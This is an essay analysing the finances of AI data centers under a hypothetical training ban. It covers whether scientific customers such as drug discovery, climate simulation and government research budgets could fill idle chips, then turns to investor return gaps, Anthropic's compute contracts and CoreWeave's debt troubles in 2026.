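Miners had been receiving roughly 13,000 ether a day, worth about $20 million. The largest similar coin, Ethereum Classic, paid out only about $600,000 a day. Many miners moved to it anyway, and its network's computing power rose severalfold within days. The network pays out the same number of coins however many machines take part, so each machine's income fell as others joined. A good gaming card would have earned about 30 cents a day while using more than 50 cents of electricity at 10 cents per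 kilowatt-hour. Many owners turned their cards off or sold them. Used cards had already lost much of their value earlier in 2022 as cryptocurrency prices fell, so it is hard to say how much the end of ether mining reduced their price.

The remaining coins behaved like a market with an elasticity of exactly one, where more machines share the same revenue. The miners struggled mainly because this revenue was tiny. AI data centers would start from a much better position, because serving users already takes around half of the leading developers' computing. AI chips also cost so little to run that owners would probably keep them on even at $1.11 an hour, the lowest rent in the table.

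CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner. It started renting chips to customers before Ethereum mining ended, and later grew by buying data center chips designed for AI. Most miners couldn't do the same because their gaming cards had too little memory for large models and they couldn't afford better ones.

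## Scientific work as a source of income

Owners of AI clusters could look for scientific customers as well as chatbot users, whereas Ethereum's miners had almost no other use for their graphics cards. Drug companies can afford to rent computing at commercial rates, but weather services and university physicists depend on public budgets, and some of their programs need a kind of arithmetic that the newest AI chips do badly.

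### What a drug search computes

Most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, called the target. A search for a new drug often starts with the target's shape. Models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict that shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. Docking software then fits each molecule in a library against the protein and scores the fit. Generative models can also propose molecules that no library contains. Finally, molecular dynamics software simulates the best candidates atom by atom, in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, to estimate how tightly they bind.

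The table adds up the computing for one large search. The running times are round numbers, plausible for current software on an H100.

| Step | Number of items | Time for each | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the shapes of the target and its variants | 100 | 1 minute | 2 |
| Dock a library of molecules | 1 billion | 0.1 seconds | 27,800 |
| Design new molecules | 100,000 | 1 second | 28 |
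| Score the best molecules with a more accurate model | 1 million | 20 seconds | 5,600 |
| Simulate the finalists | 2,000 | 10 hours | 20,000 |
| Total | | | about 53,000 |

At $3 per chip-hour, this costs $160,000, and six H100s could finish it in a year. Docking is the least certain entry because a more thorough program might take two seconds per molecule, which would raise the total to about 580,000 chip-hours and the cost to $1.7 million.

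Even that is cheap by the standards of drug research. The 870,000 H100-equivalents that a ban might free at OpenAI could run about 143,000 of the cheaper searches a year, or 13,000 of the expensive ones. By comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration approves about 50 new drugs a year.

### What drug companies buy

Drug companies have bought their own AI clusters since 2025, although these are small by AI developers' standards. Eli Lilly's LillyPod, which the company calls the most powerful supercomputer in the industry, has 1,016 of Nvidia's B300 chips (R&D World, *Eli Lilly launches LillyPod, pharma's most powerful supercomputer*). Roche announced in March 2026 that it had more than 3,500 Nvidia chips across its own sites and rented cloud capacity (R&D World, *Six months in, Lilly says its supercomputer is starting to change*). Bristol Myers Squibb is installing eight racks of Nvidia's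 newer Vera Rubin chips (Davison, 2026, *Pharma group BMS doubles down on AI for research*), which makes 576 chips at the usual 72 per rack.

Compared with an H100, a B300 does about 2.25 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, and a Rubin chip should do nearly nine times as much. If all of Roche's chips were B300s, the three systems together would equal about 15,000 H100s, less than 2% of what a ban might free at OpenAI alone.

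LillyPod would cost about $49 million a year to rent at August's price for a B200. Several of the largest drugmakers spend more than $10 billion a year on research, so they could afford many such clusters if they found them useful. They are buying more computing power. *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry's most-powerful supercomputer* (Pecci, 2026) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb is betting that larger models and AI agents can speed up discovery. Lilly had about eight graphics chips for research when Thomas Fuchs, its chief AI officer, arrived in 2024. *Lilly's Chief AI Officer on the NVIDIA alliance* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Lilly and Nvidia now plan to invest up to $1 billion over five years in a joint laboratory. That sum also covers staff and equipment, but if the partners spent all of it on H100s at $3 an hour, they could rent about 7,600 for the five years.

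Lilly's choice to own its cluster is bad news for data center owners hoping to rent chips to drugmakers. Fuchs described the aim as "controlling our own destiny", and he doesn't want another company to limit Lilly's AI research. Much of LillyPod's work also isn't specifically scientific. Lilly uses it to serve an open language model of about 550 billion parameters to employees across the company, without token limits. The earlier estimates of demand already include this kind of ordinary inference. Lilly also trains its own chemistry and biology models there, some of which might become large enough to need permission under a ban.

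### Laboratories and trials set the pace

According to Lilly, a productive laboratory team can test about 2,000 molecules per target in a year, while LillyPod can evaluate billions. Testing the 2,000 finalists from the search in the table would therefore take the team about a year. Searching a second billion molecules would produce better finalists, but the team could still test only about 2,000 a year, so each further search is worth less than the one before.

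Clinical trials take much longer. "You cannot accelerate a cancer trial or a neuro trial, the bottleneck is biology," Fuchs told R&D World. Suppose a drug takes four years to reach its first trial and another six to reach patients. If computing halved the first stage, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of ten. In Fierce Biotech's *Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare*, Lilly's digital chief, Diogo Rau, calls the idea of discovering medicines in three months damaging hype. Fuchs thinks it could take a decade before AI can carry a drug candidate through the whole process.

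Better predictions could be worth far more than faster ones. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If computing raised the success rate from 10% to 15%, the same trials would produce 50% more drugs, and a drugmaker would gladly pay for several LillyPods. But companies won't know whether this works until molecules designed this way have been through trials, and a data center owner with loan payments due next year can't wait that long.

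### Weather forecasts and climate simulations

Running and improving AI weather models like GraphCast would hardly fill a data center. Google DeepMind, which published GraphCast in 2023, trained it on four decades of past weather, using 32 of its own chips for about four weeks. The model predicts the next ten days in under a minute on a single chip. A weather service that wanted 50 slightly different forecasts, to judge how uncertain the outlook is, could run them four times a day on one chip in a total of less than three and a half hours. Training took roughly 9 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. That is just below the level at which MIRI's draft would begin to require permission, so weather services could probably keep improving such models under a ban.

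Physical simulation is a much larger source of demand for computing. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the width of the cells requires four times as many columns of air and about twice as many time steps, so the computation grows about eightfold. Going from cells 9 kilometers wide, a common size for global forecasts, to 1 kilometer takes 9³, or about 730, times as much computation. With the smaller cells, the model can represent individual thunderstorms instead of estimating their average effect.

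In 2025 a European team ran a climate model called ICON with cells 1.25 kilometers wide on 20,480 chips of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Each chip combines a processor with the same generation of graphics chip as the H100. The team simulated about 146 days of climate per day of computing. One simulated year therefore takes

(365 ÷ 146) × 24 × 20,480 ≈ 1.2 million chip-hours,

and a 30-year simulation takes about 37 million, or $111 million at $3 an hour. About 200 such simulations would keep 870,000 H100s busy for a year. Climate scientists could easily propose that many, because they want to compare several models under several levels of emissions and repeat each run from different starting conditions. AI can't simply replace these simulations, since a model trained on past weather may be wrong about a climate that nobody has observed.

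Weather services spend much smaller sums on computing. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) agreed in 2020 to pay up to $505 million over ten years for its forecasting supercomputers, or about $50 million a year, enough to rent about 1,900 H100s. The UK planned to spend £1.2 billion over ten years on computing for its Met Office, enough to rent about 6,000.

### Why AI chips are losing 64-bit arithmetic

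Physical simulations often need more precise numbers than AI models do. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, a 32-bit number about seven, and the 8-bit numbers common in AI one or two. Suppose a program uses 32-bit numbers to track air pressure that starts at 101,325 pascals and rises by 0.001 pascals at every step. The 32-bit numbers in that range are about 0.008 apart, so the program rounds each result back to 101,325. After a million steps, a 64-bit program would show the pressure up by 1,000 pascals, while the 32-bit program would show no change.

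Programmers can avoid some of this by storing small differences instead of large totals, and several weather services now run most of their forecasts in 32 bits. Molecular dynamics programs for drug discovery also do most of their calculations in 32 bits. But many other simulations still depend on 64-bit arithmetic (FP64).

Chip designers have little reason to provide 64-bit arithmetic for AI customers. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so a 64-bit unit takes up the space of many 8-bit ones. In the B300, Nvidia gave nearly all of that space to low-precision arithmetic.

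The table compares each chip's peak FP64 speed with the speed of its memory. Most of the figures come from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how many 64-bit operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Arithmetic speed limits programs that need more operations per byte than this, and memory speed limits those that need fewer.

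| Chip | FP64 speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 34 to 67 | 3.35 | 10 to 20 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 8 | 9.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 22 | 1.5 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 23.3 | 0.21 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 8 | 0.16 |

A common step in weather and fluid simulation updates each cell from its six neighbors, which takes about half an operation per byte of data. Matsuoka (2026) works through this case for the B300 in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*. The B300's memory could supply data for 4 trillion operations a second, but its FP64 units can do only 1.3 trillion. By the same method, an H100 can do about 1.7 trillion, so the older and much cheaper chip is faster for this step. Rubin reaches 11 trillion because its memory is so fast.

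Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of scientific code on AMD's chips and found that memory speed limited most of them. They estimate that the speed of FP64 arithmetic would instead limit about 50 of the 131 on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

How much an owner could earn from physical science therefore depends on which chips it has. H100s would be the first chips that newer ones displace from serving agents, but they are among the best for simulation, unless inspectors slow the links between them. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which make up much of DeepMind's and Anthropic's capacity, have no FP64 units.

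### What emulation can recover

Software can combine many low-precision calculations into one high-precision result. The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, whose newer version replaces each large number with its remainders after division by several small ones. To multiply 17 by 23, for instance, a program could use the divisors 7, 8 and 9. The remainders of 17 are 3, 1 and 8, and those of 23 are 2, 7 and 5. Multiplying them in pairs and taking remainders again gives 6, 7 and 4. The correct answer, 391, is the only number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 with those remainders. To reach FP64 accuracy with 8-bit integers, a program needs 15 or 16 divisors, so it replaces one slow FP64 matrix multiplication with 15 or 16 fast 8-bit ones.

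On the GB300, which uses the B300 chip, emulation is much faster than the FP64 units for big matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 1.1 trillion operations a second from the FP64 units and 74 to 88 trillion from emulation with 8-bit floating-point numbers. For the smallest matrices they tried, emulation was slower. It also raised the memory needed for two large matrices and their product from 37.5 gigabytes to between 100 and 120. Integer emulation on the same chip never reached the ordinary FP64 speed of a B200, because Nvidia also cut the B300's integer units sharply, as *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) points out.

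Emulation can also be inaccurate. Świrydowicz and colleagues rescaled two matrices by powers of two that leave their exact product unchanged. The FP64 units returned the same answer every time, but the emulated answers drifted and were badly wrong once the powers ranged from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴.

The larger dispute is over how much scientific computing consists of multiplying large matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate less than 10%, and matrix multiplication wasn't the main work in ten of the eleven applications they examined. They work for AMD, which will soon sell a chip with strong FP64 hardware, so their conclusion suits their employer, although they criticize AMD's own MI455X just as strongly.

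Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, thinks programmers can recast most of the other common calculations as 8-bit matrix multiplication. His model puts the B300's emulated FP64 speed at about 135 trillion operations a second, and in the model's upper-bound estimates every workload he studied runs at least as fast as on an H100. He concedes that the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many materials and turbulence programs use, would run 5 to 7 times slower than the chip's memory allows. With existing software, some calculations on sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, would also have to run on the FP64 units.

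Matsuoka's figures are predictions, and he has not yet published measurements to test them. The best result Świrydowicz and colleagues got from a GB300 was about two thirds of his figure for that chip. Nvidia's own claim for emulation on Rubin is 42% of his figure. For the next few years, an owner of B300s should probably expect scientific customers for AI models, molecular simulation and large matrix problems, but not for most older physics programs, which somebody would have to rewrite first.

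### Materials and fusion

Researchers look for new materials by calculating how electrons are arranged around atoms. In the most common method, the computation grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a sample twice the size takes eight times as long to calculate. AI models trained on the results can now estimate many of the same properties in a tiny fraction of the time. In 2023 Google DeepMind used such a model to identify 380,000 crystals that should be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. As in drug discovery, chemists already have far more predictions than they can test.

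Fusion researchers simulate the turbulence that lets heat and particles escape from a reactor's magnetic field, and a detailed simulation can occupy a whole supercomputer. Better methods save computing here too. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes new mathematics and machine learning that will let engineers design leak-proof magnetic fields ten times faster. But engineers might then test ten times as many designs and need as much computing as they do now.

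Neither field has money on the scale of AI. The entire US fusion research program received $790 million in 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. That would rent about 30,000 H100s for a year at $3 an hour, with nothing left for staff or experiments. The department's much larger program for materials, chemistry and related research received $2.3 billion for 2026, according to the *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, but it also has to pay for laboratories and scientists.

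### What governments have budgeted

The Genesis Mission is the most ambitious American program for AI in science. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. By October 2026 it had 297 projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

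The announcements have been much larger than the appropriations. In July the White House said that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, but that includes research grants, datasets and facilities as well as computing (MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*). The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for 2027 to support seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Both chambers rejected the request to give that sum to the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Later that month Congress had still not passed a 2027 budget, so the program was running on 2026 funding under a stopgap due to expire on December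 11. "We are limited by funding," its director, Darío Gil, said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The department's chief of staff had already said in April that it needed "a lot more" (FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*).

Companies have promised Genesis another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens and other help. This is discouraging for data center owners, because AI companies are giving computing to science rather than selling it.

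The department's ordinary program for scientific computing received $1.12 billion for 2026, of which $784 million went to supercomputers and networks. For 2027 the administration requested about 1% less. Other science budgets face larger proposed cuts. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the same request would end the department's funding for climate research, the obvious customer for kilometer-scale simulation, and cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Congress refused most of the cuts the administration sought for 2026, so it may refuse these as well. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Gil disputes reports of his office diverting other research money to Genesis.

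The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, or about €1 billion a year. One of these supercomputers, JUPITER, costs about €500 million in European and German money, including six years of operation. China's central government budgeted 398 billion yuan (about $55 billion) for science and technology in 2025, but it doesn't publish a comparable figure for scientific computing. China's state-backed data centers had plenty of spare chips that year, which scientists evidently didn't use, partly because the chips were weak and the software was incompatible.

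### How many chips science could fill

At $2 per chip-hour, a chip costs $17,520 a year, so filling 870,000 H100-equivalents would cost $15.2 billion a year. At August's price of $3, it would cost $22.9 billion. The lower price may be more realistic, since a ban would push rents down. Filling the 3.1 million H100-equivalents freed at all five leading developers would cost $81 billion a year at $3.

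The table shows how many H100s several American agencies could rent with their entire budgets. The figures for NOAA, the Weather Service and the Office of Science come from Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026).

| Budget | Yearly amount | H100s at $3 an hour | Share of 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, Senate draft for 2027 | $0.47 billion | 18,000 | 2% |
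| Department of Energy supercomputers and networks, 2026 | $0.78 billion | 30,000 | 3% |
| National Weather Service, 2026 | $1.46 billion | 56,000 | 6% |
| All of NOAA, 2026 | $6.17 billion | 235,000 | 27% |
| Department of Energy Office of Science, 2026 | $8.4 billion | 320,000 | 37% |
| NSF, 2026 | about $8.8 billion | 335,000 | 38% |

The last three add up to $23.4 billion. The United States would have to spend all of it, including the money for satellites, particle accelerators and researchers' salaries, to fill OpenAI's freed chips at August's rent. Congress isn't planning large increases. *Fleischmann Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 9022* gives $8.5 billion for the Office of Science in the House's 2027 bill, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* allots NOAA $6.2 billion.

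Scientists want much more computing than they get. Requests for time at the Department of Energy's center in Berkeley exceed its capacity by a factor of 3 to 10 every year, and two programs that award time on the department's largest machines receive three and five times as many requests as they can grant. But successful applicants don't pay for the time, so they have little reason to limit their requests.

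Suppose Congress nevertheless raised the department's spending on supercomputers and networks fivefold, to $3.9 billion, and the department spent all of it on H100s. Suppose also that ten drug companies each rented $500 million of computing a year, about ten times the cost of a LillyPod. Both assumptions are generous. The department and the companies would together use about 340,000 H100s, or 39% of the chips freed at OpenAI but only 11% of those freed at all five developers.

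### Science that its users can't pay for

The amount scientists can pay is a poor measure of what their work is worth. For example, a weather service gives its forecasts away. If a $200 million simulation program reduced $100 billion of yearly storm damage by 1%, the public would save $1 billion a year, but the service couldn't charge anyone for the benefit. The same is true of a climate projection or a new mathematical method that anybody can copy. Private customers will buy too little of such work, which is the standard argument for governments to pay for it.

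Fuchs thinks medicine would be in "a totally different place" if a tenth of the world's computing went to human health. Epoch AI estimates that the world had 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting a tenth of them at $3 an hour would cost $42 billion a year, nearly as much as the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research. That money would also have to pay for the laboratories and trials that already limit Lilly.

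If a ban left chips idle, buying computing time on them would become more attractive to the government. Operating an H100 costs about $1,300 a year, so keeping 870,000 running would cost $1.1 billion a year, roughly the budget of the Department of Energy's scientific computing program. The government should buy a great deal of computing at that price, but owners who sold at it would have nothing left for loan payments. For owners to break even over six years at a 10% return, the government would have to pay about $10 billion a year, or nine times the program's budget.

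A legislature might still pay the higher price to win owners' support for a ban. That would be compensation for investors, and the legislature should compare its cost with other ways of compensating them. As science policy, $10 billion of chip time would be hard to defend against $10 billion of grants, which can pay for researchers. A laboratory that has just lost its researchers has little use for extra chips. Gil says that preparing datasets for AI still takes a huge amount of work and that many scientific instruments need upgrading. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the Genesis money but worried that it came alongside a proposed 55% cut to the NSF.

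Research agencies could more easily buy the hours that other customers don't want. If users rent an H100 for 60% of the year at $3 an hour, it earns about $15,800. Selling the remaining hours to a research agency at 50 cents each would add $1,750, or 11%, and use a few hundred dollars' more electricity. Docking and small molecular simulations suit this arrangement because they can stop when full-price users return and resume at night. Kilometer-scale climate simulations would be a poor fit because each needs thousands of chips at once for days at a time.

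## The gap between permitted income and what investors were promised

Selling spare chip-hours to researchers would bring owners a little income, but investors and lenders financed AI data centers because they expected far more. In October 2026, Gartner estimated how much the owners would have to earn. CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices the same week.

### Gartner's estimate

Gartner calculated that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, pay its financing costs and earn a 12% annual return, IT-Online reports. Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue attributable to the data centers, which is $4.9 trillion short. It also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. That figure includes mergers and takeovers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5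 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*, so lenders to some of those companies might still get their money back.

The gap depends heavily on the 2030 cutoff. Owners plan to spend $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, including nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and $6 trillion over the following four years, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion gap in AI investment returns by 2030*. Since $8.5 trillion is only $1 trillion more than the planned spending, Gartner seems to require revenue earned by the end of 2030 to cover nearly the whole cost of a chip bought that year.

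Suppose instead that owners recovered each year's spending in five equal annual payments starting the following year, and that spending rose steadily from $1.1 trillion in 2027 to $1.9 trillion in 2030. At a 12% return, the payments due by the end of 2030 would total about $3.9 trillion, and running costs would add about $0.3 trillion. The combined total is much closer to the revenue Gartner forecasts. The plans would still be risky, because another $6.5 trillion of payments would fall due after 2030, and Gartner doesn't expect owners to reach a 12% return before the end of 2032.

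The industry disputes Gartner's view of demand. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that its computing was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" (Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2*). CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, wrote to staff that the company's signed contracts more than covered its debts (CNA's *CoreWeave CEO notes strong backlog in memo to reassure staff*). Even if both are right about 2026, Gartner could still be right about 2030, because owners plan to add several times as much capital by then.

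### What the installed clusters need to earn

A training ban would make much of that gap irrelevant, because owners wouldn't need to earn a return on clusters they never built. They have not yet spent most of the $7.5 trillion, and a ban would remove a main reason for spending it. They would still lose some deposits and half-finished buildings.

Gartner's figures for 2025 and 2026 add up to about $1.5 trillion, and Epoch AI's chip count gives a similar total. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would have cost between $540 billion and $720 billion, including their buildings, based on the earlier cost estimates for the B200 and the H100. Adding nearly $1 trillion for 2026 brings the total to between $1.5 trillion and $1.7 trillion. Some of the 2026 money went into sites still under construction, so the clusters now running cost less than that.

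The capital recovery formula gives the yearly income that would repay this investment. At 12% over five years, each $1 trillion needs

$1 trillion × 0.12 / (1 − 1.12^−5) ≈ $277 billion a year

before running costs. Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt site imply running costs of about 2.4% of the construction cost each year, or another $24 billion. The first row of the table assumes that the five leading developers still use 38% of the world's AI computing, as they did at the end of 2025, and spend half of that on research and training.

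| Capital | Cost | Income needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training clusters at the five leading developers | $0.29 trillion | $86 billion |
| Everything installed by the end of 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $450 billion |
| Everything planned from 2025 to 2030 | $7.5 trillion | $2.26 trillion |

If limits on new chips extended the useful lives of chips in the installed clusters to eight years, owners would need about $340 billion a year instead of $450 billion. If investors also settled for a 6% return, owners would need $280 billion a year.

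At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $450 billion. The actual gap is smaller, because other companies use most of the chips. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose advertisements and counts the income as advertising revenue.

A fairer comparison is between the rent the two developers pay and the cost of the chips they use. Anthropic's computing costs were running at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter, and OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $50 billion in 2026. Together they used about 18% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The same share of the $1.5 trillion investment would require about $83 billion a year in income, slightly less than their combined rent of $89 billion. If their share has since risen to 25%, the required income would be $113 billion, well above that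 rent.

Investors, rather than customers, pay much of OpenAI's share of that rent. A ban would also stop the work that many of the rented chips do now.

Anthropic would have to find new work for an especially large number of chips. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026, well above the even split assumed earlier for the third quarter. Serving paying customers took at most 27%. A ban might still permit some internal use, such as employees writing software with Claude. If it permitted none, Anthropic would need about three times as much customer demand to keep the same chips busy. It has room to attract that demand by cutting prices, since Tom's Hardware estimates that it keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the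 cost of serving customers.

To earn the promised return, the installed clusters would need about $2.3 trillion in revenue over five years, or 63% of what Gartner forecasts through 2030. Revenue could therefore fall well below the forecast and still be enough. But Gartner presumably expects part of that revenue to come from better models. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue stayed at its autumn 2026 level, the two companies would take in only $540 billion in five years. The promised return therefore depends on revenue growing for several more years with the models customers already have.

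### Contracts that would outlast a ban

Canceling future data centers would be difficult for companies that have already signed contracts to use them. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to a confidential prospectus that Reuters saw in September (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). About 80% of that sum is in contracts that Anthropic either can't cancel or must pay regardless of how much it uses.

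Later totals are higher. Tom's Hardware added up deals worth $782 billion to $807 billion in the October filing, and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* gives $895.4 billion through 2045. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against comparing the September and October totals directly, because the October total combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

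The table lists the five deals with the largest stated amounts in the October filing, using the amounts and exit terms that Tom's Hardware reports. Each yearly figure is the deal's amount divided by the number of years in its term, except for SpaceX's, which is the yearly rate at full delivery.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Average per year | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | $161.2 billion | Five years after delivery | $32 billion | Only after a default |
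| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | $37 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | $16 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | $7 billion | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver |

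If Anthropic left the SpaceX deal, the other four deals would still cost about $66 billion a year on average, nearly all of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. Payments will start lower, because suppliers deliver the chips gradually. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough for about two years of such payments. But its income could drop quickly, because about 80% of its revenue depends on usage, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, and customers can cut their spending long before Anthropic can cut its own.

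Anthropic might argue that a training ban had destroyed the purpose of these contracts, which courts occasionally accept as grounds for ending a contract. The argument would probably fail, because Anthropic could still use the chips for inference.

OpenAI's plans are larger and less firm. Altman said in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That is $175 billion a year, more than four times its annualized third-quarter revenue in 2026. Some of that rested on preliminary agreements. The timing of a ban would also matter, since OpenAI hasn't yet begun to use some of the sites it has agreed to rent. Its Ohio campus, for instance, should start operating only in 2028 (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion on the leases there, but each guarantee generally takes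 effect only when its lease begins, so a ban in 2027 could stop the project before Nvidia owed anything.

### Who loses first

Who loses money first depends on how each deal divides the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion debt deal that finances part of Anthropic's computing. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders provide $30 billion of senior debt, mostly at 5.75% interest, which Broadcom backs. They also provide $4.5 billion of junior debt at 8.5%, which Broadcom does not back. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. A sale would repay the senior lenders before the junior lenders, and Broadcom would cover whatever the senior lenders were still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

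Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the chips sold for only $15 billion because nobody could train on them. The senior lenders would get the $15 billion from the sale and $15 billion from Broadcom. The junior lenders would lose everything. TPUs are especially at risk of selling for a low price because fewer companies can use them than can use Nvidia's chips, as Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA points out in the UA.News article.

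Seligson and Barbuscia report in *Bond traders agonise over $70 bn of shadow credit backstops* that chipmakers and large technology companies had given roughly $70 billion of such guarantees by the time Nvidia announced another large program. Investors worry that many of these guarantees could fall due in the same downturn. A training ban could cause this quickly, because several developers might stop paying within months. Their chips would fetch low prices, and the guarantors would be selling fewer new chips just when they had to pay.

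Neoclouds can absorb much smaller losses. At the end of September, CoreWeave owed $46.8 billion and had total liabilities of $87.4 billion but only $4 billion of shareholders' equity, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early*. A 5% fall in the value of its assets would eliminate that equity. Its third-quarter operating income of $207 million covered only a quarter of its interest.

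CoreWeave's customers would give it some protection. Companies with sound credit ratings, such as Microsoft and Meta, account for about two thirds of its signed contracts, according to a Deutsche Bank estimate in UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. OpenAI accounts for about $22 billion, or roughly a fifth. Nvidia has agreed that through April 2032 it will buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. CoreWeave could probably survive the loss of OpenAI if Nvidia kept that promise, but not if Microsoft and Meta also stopped paying.

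Private lenders are exposed too. Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and BlackRock have helped finance CoreWeave (KSL's *Private credit roundup*). Oracle is a much larger business than CoreWeave, but its credit rating is low enough that a downgrade could force some funds to sell its bonds. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can absorb the largest losses.

### The markets in autumn 2026

Chip stocks fell on Monday, September 14, two days after Amodei published his first call for pacing, an early sign of how a slowdown might affect AI companies. Nvidia's shares fell 3.36%, cutting its market value by $176.6 billion, and the Nasdaq fell 0.56%, according to 郑 (2026), in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*. ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories, fell 7.25%. A Barclays strategist said people were asking whether capital spending would slow for the sake of safety.

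The appeal wasn't the only possible cause. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, as Mint's *US market crash* notes, and Nvidia had already lost about 5% in the previous four trading days. Its market value had risen by $441.5 billion on August 27, after it forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the following fiscal year. That rise was more than twice as large as the fall after the call to slow down. Some investors thought slower progress would help. Billy Leung of Global X said it would give companies more time to earn money from what they had already built (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*).

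CoreWeave's October crisis was mainly about debt. CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout* reports that the yield on bonds the company sold in June rose from 9.675% at sale to 15% by mid-October. Investors cited the company's heavy borrowing, its dependence on outside money and the risk that its chips would be obsolete before new sites opened. Max Frumes of the data company 9fin expected other AI debt to follow, but Larry Holzenthaler of Catalyst Funds thought the market was overreacting. Anthropic's slower revenue growth became public in the same week as Gartner's report, which gave investors more reason to doubt future income.

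Lenders were so worried about CoreWeave that five-year insurance against default on its bonds cost about 10.38% of the insured amount per year, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). Covering $10 million of bonds therefore cost about $1 million a year. If bondholders could recover 40% after a default, a common assumption, that price implies a 58% chance of default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers charge extra for taking the risk. In November, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%.

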